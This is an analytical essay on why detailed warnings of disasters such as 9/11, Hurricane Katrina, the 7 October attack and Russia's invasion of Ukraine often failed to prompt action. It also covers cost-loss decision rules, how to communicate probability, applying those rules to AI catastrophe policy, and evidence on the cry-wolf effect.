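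Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, thought the commission had learned the wrong lesson. His book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) is pessimistic about how far any reform can help. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of his work in the *Alberta Law Review*, explains his reasoning. Like Wohlstetter and Betts, Posner stresses that evidence is scattered and ambiguous, and he warns against hindsight bias. Analysts may have had no practical way to reach the interpretation that would have predicted an attack, especially an unprecedented one, such as the use of airliners as missiles.

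Posner adds a paradox, quoted in Anderson's *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). A surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and the odds are against it, because the victim discounts such attacks and because there are many more possible attacks of this kind than likely attacks by strong enemies.

Suppose there are 200 independent kinds of possible attack, each with a 1 percent chance of happening in the next ten years. An analyst would be right to call any one of them unlikely, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 87 percent. When one does, an inquiry will find a memo in which somebody imagined it and another in which somebody dismissed it, and the dismissal will look like a blunder. The FAA's 1999 judgement may have been a reasonable dismissal of this kind.

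The 9/11 Commission opened its chapter with a warning about hindsight, quoting Wohlstetter. Posner's objection works better against some of the commission's claims than others. It is hard to blame anyone for failing to pick the right plot out of so many reports, but easier to blame them for weak defences that several plots could have exploited. After an airliner crashed in 1996, a commission under Vice President Al Gore reviewed aviation security. Its report did not mention suicide hijackings, but it did criticise the lax screening of passengers and what they carried on board. So officials had a reason to tighten screening without imagining the attack of 2001. The 9/11 Commission lists other such measures, including stronger cockpit doors and longer no-fly lists.

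It is unclear whether those measures would have stopped the hijackers. Richard Falkenrath (2004), in his review of *The 9/11 Commission Report*, complains that its discussion of the four failures never explains how different policies could have prevented the attacks. Falkenrath was not a neutral critic, because he had been a deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House. But Clarke conceded that his own advice would not have prevented the attacks, even if the government had adopted it at once.

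One way to avoid the problem of hindsight is to look at disasters that officials had demonstrably imagined in detail beforehand. If the government failed in 2001 because it lacked imagination, officials should have handled these disasters much better.

### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Much of the city lies below sea level, behind levees that would trap floodwater inside. State officials began planning for a direct hit in 1999 and asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000, but they did not hold a proper exercise until 2004.

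The Senate's homeland security committee traced those years in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of its 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina. FEMA did not answer the first request. A later contract moved in "starts and stops" because of budget problems, staff transfers and disagreements over its scope. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary agencies spent eight days responding to an imaginary storm called Pam. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a storm with winds of 120 miles an hour and up to 20 inches of rain, with water over the levees and more than a million people evacuated. The planners expected 67,000 deaths. They also expected hospital generators to run out of fuel and 200,000 to 300,000 people to need evacuation after the storm passed.

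The resulting draft plan was very detailed in places. The Sun Journal (2005) describes colour-coded diagrams of loading docks for water and ice that marked where to put traffic cones and rubbish bins. But the plan did not specify which hospitals or airports to use. The planners also assumed that water would flow over the levees, whereas in Katrina the levees broke, and their estimated death toll was many times too high.

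Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, thirteen months after the exercise. The most damaging gap was transport. Officials had known for years that about 100,000 people in the area had no means of leaving. At a follow-up workshop in late July 2005, participants judged that planning for "the buses and the people" was less than 10 percent complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The participants' timetable called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged them.

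By that timetable, the buses should have been waiting by about 4 a.m. on 27 August. FEMA's contractor delivered the draft transport plan that day, and at 9 a.m. FEMA staff viewed slides that predicted damage worse than Pam's. According to the Senate's findings in *Hurricane Katrina*, analysts at the Department of Homeland Security also reported before landfall that the levees might break. So officials had both a detailed scenario and a precise tactical warning, but the deadline for having the buses in place had already passed.

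The work was held up when a workshop planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Accounts differ on why the exercise itself left out evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses said that other studies had covered it. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, blamed funding cuts, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). She said the original plan was to simulate an evacuation from a stronger storm that breached the levees.

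Rescue crews used Pam's plan of taking people to high ground and then to medical staging areas, and saved thousands. Many of those rescued then waited for days without food or water because there was no transport to move them on. FEMA's director recalled that the Pam book was "flying everywhere" as Katrina approached, but the exercise could not give any official both the duty and the money to hire the buses. The House Select Committee that investigated Katrina compared it with 9/11 and called Katrina "a failure of initiative" rather than of imagination.

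The scenario rehearsed in Pam also contradicted nobody's beliefs. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former head of response, said that everyone in his profession had known about the "New Orleans scenario" for years. By his account, the turning point for funding further work was the Asian tsunami of December 2004 rather than Pam. After the tsunami, FEMA's director became "obsessed with catastrophic events".

### Jericho Wall

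Israel had even less need to imagine the attack of 7 October 2023, because it already had Hamas's written plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". Officials had dismissed the plan as "totally imaginative", but Hamas followed it closely. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that the document was about 40 pages long and called for a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider.

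In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had carried out a day-long exercise that resembled the plan. Officers in the division responsible for Gaza did not accept that the exercise meant an attack was coming.

*Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) offers a better explanation. Itai Shapira, a retired colonel in Israeli military intelligence, uses the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. In a situational surprise, the enemy does something unexpected that still fits the victim's general picture of the world. In a fundamental surprise, that picture is wrong. Shapira considers the October 2023 attack a fundamental surprise because Israeli commanders and intelligence officers had failed to notice that their assumptions about deterring Hamas and about the border defences no longer held.

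This helps explain why so much detail achieved so little. Details of a plan show what an enemy would like to do, but not whether it is able and willing to do it. The Israelis already believed Hamas was weak and cautious, so they took an ambitious plan for a fantasy, and each further ambitious detail made it look more like one. Better evidence of capability might have changed their minds. The July exercise was evidence of that kind, but they interpreted it in light of the same belief.

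Shapira wants intelligence officers and commanders to test such beliefs together, in addition to watching for particular attacks. He acknowledges a risk of politicisation, in which analysts confirm what their commanders already think. Responding to a warning with no date would also have required Israel to keep more troops near Gaza indefinitely, at a time when its army was busy in the West Bank.

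### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The American and British warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 were more complete than the others. In early December 2021 American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps as soon as early 2022. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that an invasion could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on the 20th, and urged Americans to leave Ukraine within 48 hours. On 17 February, a week before the invasion, Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council to expect a manufactured pretext, then missiles and cyberattacks, then an advance on targets that included Kyiv.

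The predicted timing was close but not exact. News reports based on American briefings had pointed to 16 February, and when that day passed quietly, doubters had an argument.

Many already doubted American and British intelligence because of its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that the French had not believed the warnings of a Russian invasion because his services expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that it would deter Putin.

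Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had another reason to play down the warnings. He complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, and later told *The Washington Post* that preparing the public openly would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. Ukraine declared a state of emergency and called up reservists only on the eve of the invasion. It is unclear how far he disbelieved the warnings and how far he believed them but thought an open response too costly.

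### What detail could not overcome

The table compares the five cases. Only the two lower levels of action apply, because the two higher ones concern limits on AI developers.

| Case | Detail | Source | Belief it contradicted | Cost of responding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2001, at home | Enemy known; date, target and method missing | CIA, White House staff | Attacks would come overseas | Tighter security at airports and borders nationwide | Attention |
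| Millennium, 1999 | Date, suspects, a target | Jordanian and US authorities | None of importance | A few weeks of alert | Preparation, then a relapse |
| Hurricane Pam | Effects in detail, no date | Scientists and emergency planners | None of importance | Small for planning, larger for buses and shelters | Preparation, unfinished |
| Jericho Wall | Method in detail, no date | Hamas's own plan | Hamas was too weak to attack on this scale | More troops at the border indefinitely | Attention |
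| Ukraine, 2022 | Method, scale, approximate date | US and British intelligence | A full invasion would be irrational | Economic harm and mobilisation for Ukraine; lost trade for allies | Preparation, uneven |

Detail is not enough to make institutions act. In these five cases, how much they did was only loosely related to how detailed the warning was. Jericho Wall was far more detailed than the August brief, and the response was no better. These cases are not evidence of how often detailed warnings work, because a disaster followed in four of the five.

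Disbelief and cost explain the failures at least as well as a lack of imagination does. When officials doubted a warning because it contradicted what they thought about an enemy, more detail about the attack did not address that doubt. Everyone believed the Hurricane Pam warning, but the work still stalled for lack of money and a person in charge. The cheapest and least controversial response in the table, a few weeks of alert in December 1999, was also the quickest. None of this suggests that a more vivid picture of the disaster would have been enough.

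The Ukraine warnings had some effect, even among people who doubted them. The United States and Britain sent anti-tank weapons before the invasion, and the United States moved extra troops to Poland, Germany and Romania. The two governments also published Russia's supposed plans for staged provocations, which made it much harder for Russia to present the war as self-defence. American and European officials spent the winter drafting sanctions to use if Russia attacked. Within four days of the invasion, they and other allies had moved to freeze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves.

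The shock of the invasion would probably have led to severe sanctions even without the warning. But officials cannot design measures that complex in a weekend, so the warning did much to speed them up. Planning the sanctions also took only some staff time, so a German official who thought an invasion unlikely could still help decide what Germany would do if one happened. Zelensky had no such easy option, because any visible preparation in Ukraine would have started to damage the economy at once.

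## How certain must a warning be to justify a response?

Weather forecasters have a rule for calculating how likely an event must be before a precaution against it is worth the cost. Anyone who receives a warning with a probability can use the same rule to decide on a precaution such as drafting sanctions.

### The cost-loss rule

David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the rule to the early twentieth century. Forecasters still use it. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, applies it to test whether forecasts would save their users money.

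*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives the rule from the case of an event planned for Saturday. Cancelling in advance costs the organiser C, whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the organiser should cancel when pL is greater than C, or p > C/L. With a cancellation fee of $2,000 and a possible loss of $20,000, the organiser should cancel if the chance of bad weather is above 10 percent.

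Cancelling avoids the whole loss, but most precautions against a catastrophe would prevent only a share of it, r. The choice is then between two expected costs:

- Doing nothing costs pL on average.
- Responding costs C for certain, plus the loss that it fails to prevent, which is p(1 − r)L on average.

Responding is cheaper when C + p(1 − r)L < pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, and dividing by rL gives the rule:

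p > C/(rL)

The break-even probability, C/L, is often low. Studies that Richardson cites put it at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore take precautions whenever the chance of rain exceeds 3 percent. At 4 percent, the precautions will prove unnecessary 24 times in 25, but the grower will still save money in the long run. The rule includes the cost C of each false alarm, but not any effect on how people respond to the next warning.

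Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, and a government is considering three responses. The figures are imaginary.

| Response | Cost (C) | Share of loss prevented (r) | Loss prevented (rL) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | $10 million | 1% | $100 billion | 0.01% |
| Safety programme | $1 billion | 5% | $500 billion | 0.2% |
| Restriction on frontier models | $200 billion | 20% | $2 trillion | 10% |

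The probability needed to justify the restriction is a thousand times higher than the probability needed to justify the plan. The same warning can therefore justify one response while being far too uncertain to justify another.

The rule compares each response only with doing nothing. At a probability of 12 percent, the restriction has an expected net benefit of $40 billion, and the safety programme has an expected net benefit of $59 billion. If the government could choose only one, it should prefer the programme unless the probability were above about 13 percent.

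The rule also uses all five parts of specificity. The likelihood is p, and the event and the people exposed to it determine L. A recommended action lets the recipient estimate C and r, and the timing determines how long that action will remain effective.

### Acting now or waiting for a clearer sign

People who receive a warning can often wait for a better one. Jewson and colleagues extend the rule to an organiser who can cancel on Thursday for a small fee, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and risk a larger fee. The right choice depends on Thursday's forecast and how much Friday's is likely to differ from it. A local government faces a similar choice when deciding whether to build flood defences now or wait for better projections of sea level.

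With a catastrophe, delay may also make the response less effective. Suppose the loss is 100 units and a response costs 5. Responding now would prevent 80 percent of the loss, but responding later would prevent only 40 percent. A government that waits will respond only if it receives a signal, such as an alarming test result. The signal appears in 80 percent of cases where the catastrophe is coming and in 10 percent of cases where it is not.

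| Step | If p = 10% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a true signal (p × 0.8) | 8% | 4% |
| Chance of a false signal ((1 − p) × 0.1) | 9% | 9.5% |
| Chance of any signal | 17% | 13.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a signal | 8/17 = 47% | 4/13.5 = 30% |
| Average cost of responding later (chance of any signal × 5) | 0.85 | 0.675 |
| Average loss despite a late response (true signal × 60) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
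| Average loss when no signal appears (p × 0.2 × 100) | 2 | 1 |
| **Total cost of waiting** | **7.65** | **4.075** |
| **Total cost of acting now** (5 + p × 20) | **7** | **6** |
| **Total cost of never acting** (p × 100) | **10** | **5** |

The break-even probability for the late response is 5/40, or 12.5 percent. A signal raises the probability well above that in both columns, so responding to it makes sense.

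At 10 percent, acting now is still slightly cheaper than waiting, because the late response is only half as effective. At 5 percent, acting now costs more than never acting, and waiting is the cheapest choice. Acting now and waiting cost the same at about 8.7 percent.

Preparation can make waiting better than acting now. Suppose that spending 0.5 units on planning would let the late response prevent 60 percent of the loss instead of 40. At a probability of 10 percent, planning and then waiting would cost 6.55 units, less than acting now. Drafting sanctions before Russia invaded Ukraine was planning of this kind.

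The signal's rates of 80 and 10 percent are the least well-supported figures in this example. A weather service can count its hits and false alarms over thousands of days, but nobody has such a record for signs of an AI catastrophe. If the signal caught only half of the true cases, acting now would become the better choice at a probability of about 7.3 percent. A developer that relies on a threshold is choosing to wait, so it needs to know how often its test will miss a real danger.

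### Words and numbers for probability

People whose preparation costs and potential losses differ should act at different probabilities, so a plain statement that a storm is coming will suit only some of them. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, makes this point and calls it "absolutely critical" that users have access to probabilities.

Intelligence agencies have usually expressed probability in words. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the planners had assumed. He then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed to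 the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. If a response was worthwhile only above a 50 percent chance of attack, a reader could not have told from the estimate whether to respond.

Kent proposed a table with five grades between impossibility and certainty. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A CIA survey by David Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based vocabularies on evidence of how people understand the words, and readers understood these vocabularies better than the official ones.

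Even Kent's table is too coarse for many decisions about catastrophe. Its lowest grade, "almost certainly not", covers roughly 2 to 12 percent. That range includes both 5 and 10 percent, but in the waiting example 5 percent is a reason to wait and 10 percent is a reason to act. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans. He feared that using it too often for trivial events would weaken its effect.

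Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has tested whether numbers work better than words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

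The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression would cover, then measured how much accuracy fell using the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Rounding to three levels, like the "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence of intelligence reports, made the average score about 12 percent worse. Rounding to seven equal ranges made it about 2 percent worse on average, but 40 percent worse for the "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of participants.

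These results support using numbers, but they are weak evidence about distant catastrophes because the forecasts were made an average of only 76 days ahead. Below about 14 percent, a range that matters for many decisions about catastrophe, only the superforecasters clearly benefited from using more precise numbers. For the participants as a whole, rounding in that range made the mean score worse and the median score slightly better.

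*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information, but people who had to estimate the numbers themselves became more overconfident.

That overconfidence can be severe. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Mistaking a 60 percent chance for a 90 percent chance does no harm when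 the break-even probability is 0.2 percent, because both are far above it, but it leads to the wrong decision when the break-even probability is 70 percent.

### Applying the rule to AI catastrophe

Weather services can check their probabilities against the actual weather and correct them. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a "concerned" group put it at 25 percent. In another study, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent.

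If these were probabilities of the $10 trillion loss in the first example, the sceptics would pay for only the emergency plan, the median superforecaster would also pay for the safety programme, and the concerned group would pay for all three responses. Everyone would support the emergency plan, even though the highest estimate is 250 times the lowest. The groups need to settle their disagreement only when a response's break-even probability lies between their estimates.

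Lohn mainly objects that a single probability hides how much the expert does not know. He asks readers to imagine a die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which he calls Belief. A star is possible on four sides in six, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at one in three. Similarly, an expert who says 25 percent may have weighed strong evidence for and against, or have almost no evidence.

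The basic rule treats those two experts alike, but the difference between them matters when deciding whether to wait. New evidence would hardly change the first expert's estimate but could change the second's completely, so the second has more to gain from waiting for it. Lohn recommends asking experts for a probability, and also how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He admits that these answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

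The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think such estimates present speculation as measurement, and point out that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. But a government that rejects every estimate still has to decide whether to act. If it declines a restriction with a break-even probability of 10 percent, it is acting as though the true probability were lower. It can ask whether the evidence clearly puts the probability above or below 10 percent, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

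The size of the loss is also in dispute. If extinction counts as a loss of $1 million for each of 8 billion people, L is $8,000 trillion, and the restriction's break-even probability falls from 10 percent to 0.0125 percent. Counting future generations lowers it further. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to weigh extinction against the benefits of AI that makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. In its main scenario, society should develop such AI only if a one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If nobody can stop development, the model implies that society should spend at least 10 percent of its consumption each year on avoiding extinction, even if AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk are right. These results depend on how the model values extinction and how heavily it discounts the future, and more evidence about AI would not settle either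 question.

Even when people agree on p and L, the bodies that pay for a response may not be the ones that benefit. Suppose a developer would bear the whole cost of each response in the first example but only 1 percent of the $10 trillion loss. Its break-even probability would be 1 percent for the emergency plan, 20 percent for the safety programme and 1,000 percent for the restriction, so even a certain warning would give it no financial reason to accept the restriction. A regulator may be biased towards responding if it would be blamed for a catastrophe but lose nothing when a useful product arrives late.

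The share of the loss that a restriction prevents, r, depends on how rivals respond. If foreign developers carried on regardless, a national restriction might prevent 2 percent of the loss instead of 20, which would raise the break-even probability from 10 to 100 percent. If it put less careful developers in the lead, r could be negative, and the restriction would be a mistake at any probability. A restriction that persuaded other countries to join would have a higher r than one that did not. For expensive responses, evidence that rivals will cooperate can therefore matter as much as a more precise forecast of the danger.

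### Precaution and very small probabilities

On the precautionary view, governments should not wait to act on a catastrophic danger just because nobody can calculate its probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, relies partly on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein often criticizes precautionary rules, but he accepts that for such dangers "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Regulators would then need less evidence that the harm is probable, though Sunstein still expects them to choose the cheapest means of achieving their aim.

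John McGinnis, another legal scholar, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present, because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. The cost-loss rule can account for this objection by including the lost benefits in C, the cost term. If they raised the cost of the restriction from $200 billion to $1 trillion, its break-even probability would rise from 10 to 50 percent. McGinnis's argument is therefore strongest against broad restrictions and has little force against an emergency plan, which would not delay those benefits.

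A more general problem with precaution is that a government that acted on whatever was plausible would adopt nearly any restriction. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert has almost no evidence either way, so Plausibility is 99.7 percent and Belief is only 0.1 percent. A government that waited for Belief to exceed 10 percent would not adopt the restriction in this example.

Very large losses cause a similar problem even when the probability is clear. Suppose extinction would prevent a million billion future lives, each again valued at $1 million. The $200 billion restriction would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were just above one in a billion. By the same reasoning, a government should spend vast sums on defences against alien invasion. It might also have to do the opposite of what the warning recommends, because somebody can always suggest a one-in-a-billion chance that restricting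 AI would doom humanity, perhaps by delaying the cure for a plague.

One answer is to ignore a probability unless some evidence supports it, however large the possible loss. Any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, but it stops people from winning an argument by imagining a bigger disaster. It does not rule out most AI warnings. The sceptics' estimate of 0.1 percent is a million times higher than one in a billion. At that estimate, the emergency plan passes the test with a loss of only $10 trillion, even if future lives are not counted.

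## Do false alarms stop institutions from listening?

The cost-loss rule doesn't account for the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings because earlier ones proved false. If the effect is large, officials should warn less often than the rule implies. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, notes that the thresholds weather services use can be justified only if the effect is real, and that researchers still disagree about whether it is.

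### Electric shocks and tornadoes

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, described a long series of experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, then threatened them again to see how they reacted. In one version, three successive warnings gave them three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz reported in *It's Now or Never* that most of those who protected themselves acted as soon as the first warning began. He found that false alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour.

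In the laboratory, everyone knows that the threat has been cancelled and who made it. Tornado warnings are a harder test, and a good one, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. The National Weather Service calls this share the false alarm ratio. It varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where the ratio is higher.

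*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. These are large effects, but casualties are only indirect evidence of whether people took shelter.

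Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 residents by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio lowered the odds that a resident took any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

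They urge caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11 percent of the people they tried to reach took part. The survey covered one county per event, so there were at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare, and some other difference between the counties could explain the pattern. Residents also had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the true ratio was above half in most of the counties. It is hard to see how false alarms could change people's behaviour if people do not notice them.

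A larger study found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people online in the southeastern United States in 2016. The average false alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87 percent, but respondents guessed 39 percent. The true ratio did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58 percent said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, and the most common change of feeling was relief.

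People's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence, and Lim and colleagues also found that 44 percent expected to be more critical of the next warning. Their result for past behaviour is more useful, but it relies on memories of older events than the 2015 study's interviews did. The two surveys are consistent with a modest effect in some places, but they do not support the idea that the public stops listening after a few mistakes.

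False alarms can stop institutions from listening when they come from one local source and nothing ever follows. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, an evacuation siren went off falsely several times. The mayor told Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". *Socio-meteorology* models trust as rising after a successful forecast and falling after a failed one. In such a model, trust is hardest to maintain for rare disasters, because there are few true alarms to restore the trust lost to false ones.

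### Does stating the odds protect trust?

A forecaster can reduce false alarms by warning only when the danger is more likely, but will then miss more real events. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this approach against the simpler remedy of stating the probability.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports an experiment in which 354 students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the probability of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer advised them, and different groups received advice based on different thresholds. Half of those who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students'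 decisions matched the advice no more often than they would have without it.

| Computer advised salting at | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

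Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent cut false alarms by more than a third but made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Stating the probability improved compliance and decisions but had a smaller effect on trust. Across all the groups that received advice, average trust rose from 2.49 to 2.74 on a six-point scale.

In another of LeClerc's experiments, students who first received a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. That is a reason to state the odds from the beginning. But the students made decisions about ice on 60 imaginary nights and got immediate feedback, while a government may have to make a decision about a pandemic or a war only once in ten years.

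### Israel's alert in spring 1973

Institutions keep records and employ people to weigh evidence, so they should be less prone to the cry-wolf effect than a student or a householder. But they also have budgets and rival advisers, and a false alarm can change whose advice prevails in the next dispute.

In April and May 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was more worried and ordered a state of alert, called Blue-White, that lasted until August. The army moved equipment forward and formed new units ahead of schedule, but no attack came. Accounts differ on how many reservists the army called up and on the cost, often put at $10 million or more.

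Historians of the war usually argue that the earlier false alarm made Israel slower to react in October. The money it cost probably did less damage than the influence it gave Zeira. He had been right when more cautious people were wrong, so his opinion carried more weight when he again judged war unlikely. Elazar did not press for a full call-up until the morning of the attack.

This is the best-known case in which a false alarm may have weakened an institution's next response, but the evidence for cause and effect is circumstantial. Israeli intelligence already relied on "the Concept", its checklist of conditions for an Egyptian attack, and could have made the same mistake without Blue-White. Israel also still responded to some extent, sending more tanks to the Golan Heights in the days before the war. Some of the preparations made in the spring were still useful in October.

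The spring warning may have been right. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later wrote that he never intended to attack in May and had staged the crisis to deceive Israel. But some historians think he did plan an attack and postponed it, in which case Zeira gained his reputation by luck.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had caused the deadliest pandemic of the century. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people.

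The virus never spread significantly beyond the base, but the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December and faced thousands of claims for compensation. David Sencer, who had recommended the programme as head of the Center for Disease Control, lost his job.

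The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, what had gone wrong. They reported in 1978 that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, but nobody had given the president a figure. Their main criticism was that officials had treated making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

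The false alarm of 1976 may have damaged trust in vaccination for years, as people often say, but that effect is hard to separate from everything else that has shaped opinion about vaccines since. It changed how the government responded to later pandemic threats, but did not stop the government from responding. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic of bird flu. When another swine flu appeared in 2009, officials ordered vaccine in the spring and left the decision to use it until later. Roughly 80 million Americans were vaccinated.

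### Was it a false alarm?

A warning can fail to come true because the danger never existed, because people removed the danger in time, or because the chance of harm was always modest. Only in the first case was the warning clearly a mistake. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that authorities and the public have trouble telling a false alarm from a near miss. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, while 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason.

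How much trust a forecaster should lose after a false alarm depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10 percent, a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent, and an official thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the disaster does not happen, then by Bayes' rule the official's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47 percent. If the forecaster had said 90 percent, it should fall to about 9 percent. Ten separate warnings at 10 percent should bring it down to about 26 percent if none of the disasters happen.

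The swine flu experts would have done fairly well by this calculation if they had published their odds. They did not, so the public judged them as if they had predicted a pandemic.

A false alarm can even leave people better prepared. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant, gave a 50 percent chance of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 3 December. Nearly all seismologists rejected his theory, and no major earthquake occurred. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* credits him with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

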